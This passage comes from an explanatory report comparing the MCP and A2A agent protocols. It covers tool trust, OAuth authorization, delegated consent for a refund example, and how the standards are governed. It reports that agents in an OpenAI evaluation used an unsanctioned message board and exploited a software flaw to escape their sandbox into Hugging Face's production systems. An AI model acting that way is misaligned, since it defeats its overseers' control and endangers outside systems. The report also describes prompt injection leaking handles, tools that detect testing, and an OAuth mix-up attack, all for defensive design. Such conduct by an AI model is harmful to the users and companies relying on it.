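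Signing still makes dishonesty riskier. The company cannot easily deny publishing a claim it signed, so the shop can use the card as evidence in a dispute. The card is only useful for this if the claim is specific enough to be proved false. "Handles refunds" is too vague, but bank records can contradict "pays approved refunds within five days." This is another argument for fixing the meaning of terms, since precise terms make false claims easier to disprove, though they don't make lying less tempting.

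*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes adding signed messages and integrity protection for tool definitions to MCP. An MCP server may change its list of tools over time, so the definition a developer reviewed may not be the one the model reads a month later. Integrity protection could reveal a change to the definition, but not a change to the code behind it.

### How common the problem is

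The available counts show that there are many malicious and faulty components, but they do not measure how often descriptions are false. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the ClawHavoc attack, which involved more than 824 malicious agent skills, and Cisco's finding that 26% of the agent skills it analysed had security vulnerabilities. These skills are add-ons for an agent and are unrelated to the skills in an Agent Card.

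Both figures are second-hand, and they measure different things. A vulnerable add-on may have an accurate description and an honest developer. The count of 824 malicious add-ons comes without a total, so it does not give a rate. They would be about 8% of a catalogue of 10,000 but less than 1% of a catalogue of 100,000. Neither figure shows how often a current model would choose a tool because of a false description, which depends on the model as well as the tool.

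Anbiaee and colleagues studied a narrower failure, in which a client connected to several MCP servers runs a tool from the wrong provider. They measured how often this happened under several policies for choosing between servers. If four servers offer `lookup_order` and the client picks one at random, it picks the wrong one three times in four. Even an accurate description doesn't help then, because it describes a different program from the one that runs. Prefixes on tool names prevent name collisions, but the host should choose them, since two servers can give themselves the same name.

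### Registries, tests, reputations and certificates

Because a supplier's own description cannot settle the matter, the shop needs information from someone else.

| Remedy | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted registry | Somebody has reviewed the supplier or the tool | The tool may change after the review |
| Independent testing | Evidence of actual behaviour | Tests miss rare or deliberately hidden faults |
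| Reputation record | Results from real use | Newcomers have none, and suppliers can game the score |
| Certification | An identifiable body vouches for a claim | The certificate is only as good as the body's checks |

A registry is the simplest remedy for a small shop, which cannot inspect every server. It helps only if its operator vets the entries and records the exact version reviewed. If a tool runs on the supplier's computers, the operator cannot easily tell whether its code has changed since the review. With A2A, each company also has to choose or build its own registry.

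Testing gives more direct evidence. A tester could run `check_address` on a copy of the customer database and compare the records before and after. But a tool that alters a record in 1% of calls would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent test calls, and a dishonest developer could make the tool behave well whenever it detects a test. Testers also have to measure the right thing. Ghumare recommends the A2A Inspector and the project's Integration Testing Kit, but these check whether an agent follows the protocol, so a billing agent could pass both and still refund the wrong amount.

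Reputation records use evidence that tests cannot supply, but a single score can hide what matters. Suppose a billing agent correctly pays 1,000 refunds of 5 euros each and then fails to pay one refund of 8,000 euros. Its success rate is 99.9%, but it has failed to pay 62% of the 13,000 euros due. AgentLair (2026) proposes adding a trust score to the Agent Card, and its sample card has a score of 78, the level "junior" and a confidence of 0.85. This is a proposal from the vendor that would do the monitoring, not evidence that such scores predict anything. A shop would also need to know whether the 78 came from refunds or from an easier job. A company that can cheaply register a new identity can also abandon a bad score.

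Zou and colleagues would replace agents' own declarations of their skills and tools with signed credentials tied to each agent's identity, so that one agent cannot use another's. In *A2A Trust*, Trujillo (2026) would have a certificate authority sign the templates from which companies create agents. Both designs would make impersonation harder. But Zou and colleagues go too far when they suggest that credentials show whether advertised capabilities are genuine. In their design, the tool's provider issues its credential, so the provider may still be vouching for its own tool. They leave performance benchmarks and experience from real deployments to later papers.

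The most useful certificate for the refund would list the tester, the version tested, the number and type of refunds, and the error rate. The shop could then check the certified error rate against its own bank records and stop using the agent if they didn't match.

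## Which protections the specifications require, recommend or omit

A billing agent should have limits on the refunds it can pay, even if it has an excellent test record. MCP 2026-07-28 and A2A 1.0 both have rules about who may act and who can stop them, but the rules differ in strength. The table gives each specification's rule and clause for eight protections. "Optional" marks a feature that implementers may leave out or leave unused, and "absent" means the core protocol has no such rule.

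| Protection | MCP 2026-07-28 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller authentication | Optional (Authorization, Protocol Requirements) | MUST reject missing or invalid credentials (§3.3.2) |
| Limits on access | MUST have access controls (Tools, Security Considerations) | MUST check authorization on every operation (§13.1) |
| Human approval | SHOULD (Tools, User Interaction Model) | Optional, through `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` (§7.6) |
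| Cancelling delegated work | Optional, through `tasks/cancel` (Tasks extension) | MUST support `CancelTask`, which may fail (§3.1.5) |
| Separating instructions from data | Absent, though servers MUST sanitise tool outputs (Tools, Security Considerations) | Absent |
| Passing on delegated authority | MUST NOT forward the client's token (Authorization Security Considerations); no format for delegated permission | Optional chain of requests (§7.6.2); no format for the permission |
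| Audit records | SHOULD log tool use (Tools, Security Considerations) | Optional, through the Traceability extension |
| Escalation to a person | Optional, through elicitation (Multi Round-Trip Requests) | Optional (§7.6.2) |

Even a requirement marked MUST can be easy to meet. MCP requires servers to have "proper access controls", but a server that shows every order to every logged-in client could claim to comply. A2A requires a check on every operation but lets each agent decide what its callers may do. A tester can therefore confirm that a check exists, but can't tell from the specification whether it is the right one.

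### How a client gets permission over MCP

MCP's authorization rules apply to servers that clients reach over HTTP and build on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that a server running on the user's computer take its credentials from its environment instead.

Suppose an employee connects the support agent to the order server:

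1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, names the permission that the client needs, such as `orders:read`, and gives the address of a document about itself.
2. That document names the authorization server, the program that issues tokens for the order server.
3. The client opens a browser page, where the employee logs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the client a code.
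4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also sends a secret value that it created before step 3, to prove that it started the process.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

The order server must reject any token issued for another service, so the outside company that runs the address checker can't keep the token it receives from the shop and use it to read orders. This protection works only if the authorization server supports tokens tied to one recipient.

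If the support agent later needs to add a photograph, the server can refuse the call and name a further permission, such as `returns:write`. The client should then request the old and new permissions together. This saves the employee from approving the old ones again, but each addition makes the token more valuable to a thief. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a minimal set. But if the server's first refusal names no permission, the client should request every permission in the server's published list, so publishing a long list undoes much of the benefit of starting small.

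### The issuer check and the mix-up it prevents

A client that uses several authorization servers can send a code to the wrong one. Suppose the support agent also uses a courier's MCP server, and an attacker controls the courier's authorization server. When an employee connects the courier, the attacker's server redirects her browser to the shop's own authorization server. She sees a familiar login page and approves. The shop's server sends a code to the client, but the client started the login with the courier, so it sends the code to the attacker. The secret value from step 4 doesn't prevent this, because the client sends that to the attacker too.

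Since the July release, the client must record the issuer, an address that identifies the authorization server, before it opens the browser. If the reply contains an issuer in its `iss` parameter, the client must compare the two and discard the code if they differ. The honest server's reply would name the shop's server, not the courier's, and so reveal the mix-up. The client's action depends on two things:

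| Authorization server announces that it sends `iss` | `iss` in the reply | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | Missing | Rejects the reply |
| No | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | Missing | Proceeds |

In a mix-up, the client reads the announcement from the attacker's server, which can leave it out. If the honest server sends `iss`, the third row applies and the client detects the attack. If it does not, the fourth row applies and the attack goes undetected. Clients must compare the value, but the requirement for authorization servers to send it is only a SHOULD, so the shop's client depends on somebody else's software for this protection. The maintainers expect to make the parameter compulsory in a future version.

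Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of this is new to OAuth. He counts six refinements in the July release and thinks they matter more for MCP because one client may use many servers from different organisations. Another of the six ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them.

### Whether anybody can refuse a tool call

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. The host should also show which tools the model can use, and the client should show a call's inputs before sending them. But a `tools/call` request has no field for user approval, so the server can't distinguish a host that asks the user from one that never does. This makes the recommendation to let people deny calls hard to test from outside.

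A shop may also have good reasons not to ask an employee to approve every tool call. If the support agent handles 400 refunds a day and makes three tool calls for each, the employee would get 1,200 prompts. At five seconds each, answering them would take 100 minutes, and an employee who approves hundreds of harmless lookups may stop reading the prompts. The shop would do better to let lookups run without approval and ask about payments.

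The security guidance is stricter about installation. A client that offers one-click setup of a local server must show the exact command, warn that it runs code on the user's computer, and wait for approval. This requirement is sensible because a user installs a server only once and a malicious one could take over the computer.

### What A2A's authorization state leaves open

An A2A agent's card specifies how callers should identify themselves and can list the permissions required for each skill. According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, the 1.0 release added mutual TLS and a login method for devices without a convenient browser, and removed two outdated OAuth methods.

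A request, however, doesn't name the skill it is meant to use. The support agent writes "Please refund this customer", and the billing agent infers from the text that this calls for the refund skill. AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, points out in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that a gateway can block an MCP call by its tool name but has no such name to check in an A2A message. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow what the caller was already allowed to do, since otherwise a dishonest caller could grant itself new permissions.

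When a refund needs a manager's approval, the billing agent can set the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. If the support agent that requested the refund is working for another agent, it can set its own task to the same state, and so on up the chain until the request reaches a person. The A2A Protocol specification recommends sending any resulting credential directly to the billing agent over a secure channel outside A2A. If the credential is sent back through the chain instead, every agent along the way can see it unless the sender encrypts it.

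A2A does not define what the manager's approval covers. A newer working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, explicitly leaves the approval's scope, duration and revocation to the agent's developers, the issuer of the credential or an extension. An agent must not treat entering the state as permission to act, and it must not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task unless one of those sources specifies that it does.

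### How the refund can lose the customer's consent

Suppose the customer asks for her 40 euros back on her card. Her consent can get lost at several points, even if every program follows its specification.

When the support agent looks up the order, its token may identify the shop instead of the customer. The order server can then verify that the request comes from the shop, but not that the person in the chat bought the jacket. Anybody who has seen order number J-20881 could start a refund, unless the server also requires something like the postcode.

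When the support agent hands the refund to the billing agent, its credential again identifies the shop, and it states the customer's wishes as a sentence in a text part. If the billing agent offers 20 euros as a full settlement, the support agent can accept without asking the customer. Its answer carries the role `ROLE_USER`, as it would if she had agreed herself.

To make the payment, the billing agent might call a bank's MCP server, which might then call another bank system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to forward the token it received and requires it to obtain a separate one for the second system. This prevents a token from working on systems it wasn't meant for, and lets the logs show which program made each request. But the new token doesn't have to include the customer, the shop or the limit of 40 euros. In *MCP's Identity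 Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that an earlier version forbade forwarding without giving a standard alternative. The July version describes the separate token but has no standard way to carry the original consent with it.

AGNTCY sketches a permission that would carry more of this information. Adapted to the refund, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-481",
  "exp": 1791547200,
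  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "shop-support"}
  },
  "a2a": {"taskId": "task-9f31"},
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "actions": ["pay_to_original_card"],
    "payment_ref": "PAY-7713",
    "max_amount": 40,
    "currency": "EUR"
  }]
}
```

The customer gives the permission, the support agent receives it first, and the billing agent now acts on it. An issuer would sign the object so that neither agent could raise the limit. The object expires at noon UTC on 9 October 2026, because an earlier expiry might not give a colleague enough time to inspect the photograph.

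The payment company's software could check the amount, the card and the deadline, but not the reason for the refund. AGNTCY concedes that the receiving system cannot test an objective written in prose. The project does not issue such permissions yet, and they would also record only what the customer was asked. If the shop's form never mentioned a partial settlement, her signed permission for up to 40 euros might seem to allow one.

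An MCP proxy server may connect many clients to another company's service under one client identifier. After an employee approves the proxy once, the service may store a cookie in her browser and skip the consent question next time. An attacker can then register a client with the proxy and send her a link. If she clicks it, the service finds the cookie, and the attacker receives an authorization code without her approval. Proxy servers must therefore ask for consent separately for each client.

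### Whether the stateless design moves the risk

When MCP dropped sessions, servers began to use explicit handles and the `requestState` string to link one call to the next. Descope, which sells login software, argues that when the protocol removes an identifier, developers must take over the security function it served. This is largely right, although sessions had the same weakness, since someone who stole a session identifier could also pose as another user. The maintainers still publish guidance on that attack for older versions.

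The order server gives one customer the handle `ret_1001` for her return. In the new attack, another customer guesses the handle and asks the server to add a photograph to the return. If the server doesn't check who owns the handle, it changes the first customer's return.

The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers from treating a handle as proof of identity. It recommends that they store each handle with the user's identity, taken from the verified token. An authenticated client sends its token with every request, so the server can check that the token's identity matches the one stored with the handle. But if the token represents a whole shop, all its customers share one identity, and the server can't use that identity to tell them apart.

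A server without authentication can rely only on the handle. The specification recommends a long random one, such as a version 4 UUID, which has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. With a million handles in use, someone making a billion guesses a second for a year would have roughly a 6 in 10¹⁵ chance of finding one.

Random handles can still leak, because the model receives them and a malicious instruction in a customer's message could make it repeat one. Session identifiers, by contrast, normally stayed in the connecting software. A developer kit could also manage session identifiers for everyone, whereas after the redesign each developer has to check the handles that their own tools create. A server that needs no memory between calls avoids the problem, so the redesign improves security for simple lookups, but developers must take more care with carts, returns and other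 continuing work.

### A threat comparison of four protocols

Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, looked for risks in the designs of MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP. They sorted threats from earlier studies into three groups: authentication and access control, the supply of software components, and reliable operation. They then identified twelve protocol-level risks, judged the likelihood and impact of these risks during creation, operation and update, and combined the two into an overall rating.

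The division into phases is useful because a protection can work at first and fail later. The order server may check permissions correctly when the shop installs it, but a later update could remove the check. According to Zou and colleagues, the twelve risks include misuse of credentials across protocols. This could happen in the refund when the billing agent receives a request over A2A and carries it out over MCP.

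The ratings are qualitative judgements, not measured rates of attack. Impact depends heavily on the installation, since an unauthorized call does much less harm to a read-only copy of the order database than to the payment system. Anbiaee and colleagues call their list of design threats hypotheses, and their experiment on tools from the wrong provider tests only one risk in one protocol. They describe MCP servers as enforcing a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, but the official guidance only recommends that clients run local servers in one, so MCP does not guarantee sandboxing.

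### Six governance functions

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines whether protocols let a group of agents make decisions together under agreed rules. Its example is five agents that must decide whether a system design meets a company's compliance requirements. The paper uses six functions to compare MCP, A2A, ANP, IBM's former Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering and rating agents on the Ethereum blockchain.

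| Function | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Preserving dissent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit and replay | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

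Kang and Diponegoro give two points for full support and one for partial support, and no protocol scores more than 2 out of 12. They count only what a specification itself defines. A2A could carry votes in an extension, but they found no governance extension for it.

Several of Kang and Diponegoro's marks look wrong. They define "partial" as covering some of a function's requirements. A2A's authorization state can pass a decision up to a person, and MCP's elicitation can ask a person a question, so both protocols seem to deserve "partial" by that definition. Neither specifies when an agent must do so, which is a good reason to withhold full support.

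The ACP column is the least reliable. Kang and Diponegoro describe a protocol with message types such as propose, accept and counter, in the tradition of FIPA. Zou and colleagues describe ACP as built on ordinary web requests. If the negotiation features belong to something else, the table has no mark for deliberation. ANP lets agents exchange proposals and counterproposals about a protocol, which is at least as close to deliberation as the bargaining for which ACP is marked.

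The matrix also uses the November 2025 version of MCP. MCP's partial mark for audit is based partly on sessions. The July 2026 version removed sessions but still recommends logging tool use.

The two protocols seem to lack voting and dissent, as the matrix shows, but this matters little for the refund because a shop and a payment company settle their differences by contract, not by a vote among their agents. The refund does need escalation and an audit record, and the protocols offer a little more of both than the matrix shows.

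### Protocol rules and enforcement by the host

One response to the gaps in the first table could be to add a MUST to every row. Zou and colleagues argue for another, which is to put more protection into signed credentials. In their design, a developer, an operator and others set limits in turn, and each can only narrow the previous one. If the developer allows refunds up to 1,000 euros, the payment company up to 500 and the shop up to 40, the effective limit is 40 euros. A careless change to a policy file can't raise it, because every recipient that checks the credential can see the original limits.

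Rules of this kind are uniform, and an outsider can test them. A tester can send the order server a token issued for another service, or send a client a reply with the wrong issuer, and see whether the software rejects it. Two companies that have never dealt with each other can rely on the result without inspecting each other's software. Such rules suit authentication, checks of a token's intended recipient and a reply's issuer, and the format of a delegated permission.

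A protocol governs only the messages that programs send through it. In the OpenAI evaluation where agents used an unsanctioned message board, they also exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. AGNTCY cites the case as a reason to tie an agent's authority to its task. That would limit what an agent could do with a credential it held or stole, but it wouldn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw to bypass the permission check. Sandboxes can also fail, as this one did, so a company should not rely on one alone.

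Hosts and sandboxes can act on what a program does. A sandbox can block all network addresses except the order server and the payment company, whatever the model writes in a message. The shop can also change this rule without waiting for a new version of MCP. AGNTCY's software checks its policy at each call, so a change can take effect at the next call instead of when the token expires. The drawback is that the payment company can't see the shop's settings and has to trust what the shop says about them.

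The host should be mainly responsible for separating instructions from data. MCP lets a server label content with its audience, priority and date, but has no label to show whether a stranger wrote it. Such a label would help the host decide when to treat a session as tainted, but the host would still have to impose the restrictions that follow. Human approval of ordinary tool calls is also better left to the host, which can detect whether anyone is present to answer.

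Other protections need both a standard and software that enforces it. For a delegated refund, a standard should define how to state the 40-euro limit, and the payment company's software has to reject anything above it. AGNTCY proposes a similar division for approvals. Its software would stop a risky call and ask a person for approval, while A2A's authorization state would carry the request from one company to the other.

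An audit record also depends on both the shop and the payment company. The shop logs a tool call, the payment company logs a refund, and a shared identifier lets an investigator match the two entries. The protocol can carry that identifier, but each company has to store its log where the agent can't alter it.

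## Who writes and changes the standards

Before the shop and the payment company can match their audit records, someone has to decide whether the protocol should carry a shared identifier and whether to make it a MUST. Anthropic once made these decisions for MCP, and Google for A2A. Both protocols now belong to projects of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, but the two projects make decisions very differently.

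### From two companies to one foundation

In July 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted a governance proposal that named two Lead Maintainers, Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra, who could veto any decision. Model Context Protocol (2025) also set up a public procedure for proposing changes, inspired by those of the programming languages Python and Rust. Anthropic then donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation launched on 9 December 2025. Soria Parra still holds the veto, now together with Den Delimarsky, so the donation changed MCP's legal home more than how decisions about it are made.

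Google announced on 23 June 2025 that it was donating A2A to the Linux Foundation (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). Six other companies joined Google as founders of the new project. A2A entered the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) only on 17 August 2026, the date of the AAIF's announcement. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes this as a move from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio into its foundation for agents.

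A2A's support grew from more than 50 partners in April 2025 to more than 100 companies by the day Google transferred the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation (2025). Google owned A2A throughout that period, yet the Agentic AI Foundation argues that the protocol's supporters, many of them competitors, stay together only because no single participant controls it. Companies may want neutral ownership before they build on a protocol, but many will evidently support one publicly without it.

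### What AAIF members pay for

The Agentic AI Foundation sells three levels of membership and gives away a fourth:

| Level | Dues for Linux Foundation members | Place on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None listed |
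| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Free | None, and no voting rights |

A company outside the Linux Foundation pays $5,000 to $20,000 more. All eight Platinum places are taken. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new Gold members in February. They share a single seat, but at the list price their dues total 18 × $200,000 = $3.6 million, more than the 8 × $350,000 = $2.8 million that the eight Platinum members owe.

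The board sets the foundation's strategy. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the board also appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to set the requirements for new projects and review applications. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings. The committee does not approve changes to MCP's messages, so Platinum membership does not give a member a vote on whether a field becomes required.

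### People decide in MCP, companies in A2A

Under the rules of Model Context Protocol, technical positions belong to individuals rather than companies, and people keep them when they change jobs. The two Lead Maintainers and six Core Maintainers vote on changes to the specification. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. According to Model Context Protocol's description of the roles, Lead Maintainers serve for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the successor.

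Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to these rules. The change then needs six votes from the group of eight, to meet a two-thirds threshold, and the approval of LF Projects, the legal entity behind the project. Any three of the six members who are not Lead Maintainers could therefore block a change.

Who employs the maintainers still matters. According to Nalley, Soria Parra and the Core Maintainer Paul Carleton work for Anthropic, and Nick Cooper, their colleague on the project, works for OpenAI. The rules require Maintainers to put the project before their employer, and a Core Maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must have no tie to an organisation on either side. But the rules do not limit how many of the eight may work for one company.

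Companies hold the votes in the Agent2Agent (A2A) project. In March 2026, its governance file listed eight seats on the Technical Steering Committee, held by Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Each company appoints one employee, who has one vote. At least four members must attend a meeting, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can settle a question if only four attend. In an electronic vote, five companies must agree.

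This arrangement makes clear whose interests each vote represents, but a company can replace a representative who votes against its wishes, even if that person is right about the engineering. The eight seats are also only for the start-up phase. The committee has to choose a permanent composition, perhaps by election, to take effect 18 months after the project began, unless it sets another date. That would be December 2026, counting from June 2025.

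### One proposal from draft to final

MCP's rule for retiring features grew out of a meeting in New York on 31 March 2026, where large implementers objected to supporting old versions indefinitely. The next day, the Core Maintainers agreed that the project needed a fixed procedure. On 17 April, Delimarsky (2026) submitted a draft, *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, and named himself as its sponsor, the person who steers a proposal through review. The Model Context Protocol release-candidate announcement of 21 May, 34 days later, presented the policy as part of the new release. The proposal is now final.

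This was quick, and it helped that the author came from the small group that runs the project. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal now needs the backing of a whole working group or, exceptionally, of the Core Maintainers together. It then goes through these steps:

1. A named sponsor, acting for the group, marks the proposal as a draft.
2. The author builds a working prototype. A design on paper is not enough.
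3. The sponsor puts the proposal on the agenda of the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks. They accept it, reject it or return it with comments.
4. If they accept it, the author writes the specification text and completes a reference implementation. Somebody also writes a conformance test if the proposal changes behaviour that other programs can observe.
5. The sponsor checks these pieces and marks the proposal as final.

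A proposal without a sponsor goes dormant after 180 days, although its author can revive it by finding one.

Only established Members of the project can open a proposal in the specification's repository, and becoming a Member takes two or three months of contributions. Others have to ask a working group's lead or the sponsor to open it for them. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer and have to meet a higher standard. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, say that the Core Maintainers developed the current priorities with other maintainers and working groups. The leadership can therefore influence which ideas succeed before it votes on them.

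The release schedule also limits changes. Model Context Protocol plans a release every March and September, and a proposal has to be final about two and a half months earlier. An author who misses the mid-January 2027 deadline would normally wait until September.

### What the conformance test covers

Suppose a working group proposes a rule about currencies in tool results. Under the policy of Model Context Protocol, the proposal can't become final until a file links every MUST and SHOULD in it to a test or explains why there is none:

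| Requirement in the hypothetical proposal | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| A result with a price MUST name the currency | A test that fails if the currency is missing |
| The server SHOULD use a three-letter code | A test that gives a warning |
| The host SHOULD show the currency to the user | No test, because the messages do not show what is on the screen |

The reference implementation must also pass the tests. Previously, programmers built developer kits from the English text alone, and two kits that behaved differently could both be described as compliant. A kit in the project's top tier must now pass every test, and one in the second tier must pass 80%.

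The tests can cover only what another program can observe. They cannot check, for instance, whether a host lets a person refuse a tool call. Proposals that only recommend ways to harden an implementation are exempt. The conformance rule therefore improves compatibility more than safety. The deprecation policy needed no test because it changed the project's procedures, not the protocol's messages.

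### When a feature may disappear

The Model Context Protocol project deprecated Sampling, which lets a server use the host's language model, in its 28 July 2026 release. Under the project's policy, a feature must stay deprecated for at least twelve months before the maintainers can remove it in a new release. The March 2027 release is too early, so they could first remove Sampling in the release planned for 28 September 2027. The Core Maintainers can also keep it longer.

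The release-candidate announcement said that each removal would require a separate proposal, but the final policy does not require one. If attackers are exploiting a feature and nobody can fix it in place, the maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days.

These rules are a clear improvement. In 2025, MCP gained a way to put several calls into one message and lost it 84 days later, without a deprecation period. But the rules still have gaps. The proposal allowed deprecation on three grounds, such as negligible use, and the working version from Model Context Protocol adds "any other reasons the Core Maintainers deem appropriate". The project also has no shared data on use, so it relies on reports from the maintainers of developer kits. A developer whose kit supports only the latest version could also miss the warning by updating from a release before the deprecation straight to one after the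 removal.

The list of deprecated features from Model Context Protocol (2026) shows no removals under the policy so far, so nobody yet knows how well the policy works in practice.

### Why a better standard may fail to spread

Approval does not make anyone adopt a new version. Suppose that 101 companies use an old standard, so each has 100 possible partners. Every partner a company can reach over the old standard is worth 1 point to it. Over a new standard, each is worth 1.5 points, but switching costs 10 points and the two standards do not work together. If k of its partners have switched, a company gets 1.5k − 10 points by switching and 100 − k by staying:

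| Partners that have switched | Points from switching | Points from staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 44 | 56 | 56 |
| 60 | 80 | 40 |
| 100 | 140 | 0 |

If everyone switched, each company would have 140 points instead of 100. But the first to switch would fall to −10, and a company gains by switching only after more than 44 partners have switched. As in the matching game, everyone switching and no one switching are both equilibria, and here the companies can remain stuck in the worse one. Cheaper upgrades alone would not solve this, because even if switching cost nothing, a company would gain only after more than 40 partners had switched.

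Companies can reduce the risk by supporting both standards. Suppose this deducts 20 points and everyone who adopts the new standard also keeps the old one. A company with k partners that support both then gets 1.5k + (100 − k) − 20 = 80 + 0.5k points. The first company to support both loses 20 points instead of 110, which a large company might accept. It gains only if more than 40 partners follow, because companies that keep only the old standard can still reach everybody and keep their 100 points.

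MCP's July 2026 release, which removed sessions, created this problem among real companies. The maintainers couldn't compensate anyone for switching, but they could persuade developers that others would switch too. They published a fixed text ten weeks before the release, and Model Context Protocol reports that all four of its top-tier developer kits supported the new version on release day. Cloudflare's kit did as well, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support was rolling out to Claude products.

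Such companies matter because some partners count for more than others. If a single host accounted for 45 of the order server's 100 partners, its switch alone would make the new version worthwhile for the shop. The maintainers still expect migration to take some work, especially for developers who relied on session identifiers. According to a project note on the release candidate, reproduced on *MCP*, a web page that tracks AI releases, the old version might remain in use for an undetermined time.

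Companies using IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) could gain by switching to A2A together, even if none would gain by switching alone. Suppose 100 companies were split evenly between the two protocols, and each got 1 point for every other company it could reach and lost 10 points if it switched. An ACP company that stayed would reach 49 others and get 49 points. If it switched alone, it would reach the 50 on A2A and get 50 − 10 = 40 points, so it would stay. If all 50 ACP companies switched together, each would reach 99 others and get 99 − 10 = 89 points.

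Individual users could not easily arrange such a move, but IBM could, by merging its protocol into A2A. The merger came four months after A2A's launch, when there was probably little software to rewrite. In the example, A2A's existing users gain 50 points each and lose nothing, so they have good reason to offer the other side something. IBM was not among A2A's seven founders, but by March 2026 it held the eighth seat on the steering committee. A vote on the common standard seems fair compensation to IBM for giving up its own.

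Lock-in also weakens the protection of an open licence. Anyone who dislikes the maintainers' decisions can copy the MCP specification and develop it separately, but the copy would start with no partners, like the new standard in the table. A company with a very popular host might overcome that, but the shop could not.

### The case for implementers

The people who build the software soon notice when a rule doesn't work, and they can change it without waiting for an outside committee. MCP went through five versions in its first 20 months. Proposals also need a prototype, so they get some practical testing before the vote.

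Rivals can cooperate under this arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly developed MCP Apps, the extension that lets a server display its own interface, and ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code all support it. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutral governance for this cooperation, but MCP Apps appeared only 48 days after the AAIF's launch and built on two existing projects, so the two companies may well have developed it without the foundation.

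When a protocol changes quickly, everyone who builds on it has more work to do. A company that wrote its software for MCP's 2025 versions had to deal with a feature that was removed after 84 days, and then with the removal of sessions. MCP's new release calendar and deprecation policy make changes somewhat slower but more predictable, much as an older standards body would.

### The case for formal bodies

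The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publish standards for the internet and the web, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers nearly every industry. ISO's members are national standards bodies, so a country without a large AI company can still vote. Formal bodies also have appeal procedures. The author of a rejected MCP proposal can revise and resubmit it, but nobody in the project can overrule the Lead Maintainers. Being able to appeal matters most for less arbitrary rules, such as what counts as consent to a refund, because the losing side has to accept the result.

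The rules of MCP and A2A give these bodies no role in approving changes. The W3C community group's white paper on the Agent Network Protocol and the IETF drafts on agent networks and signed MCP messages are only proposals.

Formal groups could also build on a protocol that others maintain. *For review*, a draft charter circulated on a W3C mailing list, proposes this for agents' memory. The group would collect use cases, define profiles for compatible systems and write tests, while the protocol remains a separate document. That document is on the independent track and, if published, would appear alongside the IETF's standards without being one. A similar group for payments could define "refunded" and "damaged" without agreeing on how A2A sends a message. This process would be slower than two companies writing their own extension, but it would give shops and consumer groups a better chance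 to object before the definitions spread.

### The case for governments

Governments can require protections that vendors have little reason to add. For example, an audit record of every refund costs the payment company money and may help a customer prove a mistake. A company that pays for good records has higher costs than rivals that don't, but a law would make them all bear the expense. It could also settle who bears the loss when an agent refunds the wrong person, which no message format can do by itself.

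The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly develops measurements and voluntary guidance, so a binding rule would usually have to come from a legislature, a regulator or a public buyer's contract.

Laws change slowly, which is a problem if they copy technical details. A rule written in 2025 that required companies to log MCP's session identifier would have become useless for the July 2026 version. A better rule would require a company to show who authorised each refund and let the protocol's maintainers decide which fields carry that information. A government could also help in the lock-in example by setting a common deadline, which could get enough companies to switch at once. But it could also lock in a poor standard, so it should be much more cautious about choosing a protocol than about requiring a result.

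### Whose vote is missing

The AAIF grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 between December 2025 and August 2026, according to Axios. Several members have a direct interest in refunds. American Express and Worldpay are Gold members, and an executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, represents the Gold members on the board. Shops and payment companies are thus represented in the foundation to some extent, but the customer with the torn jacket is not.

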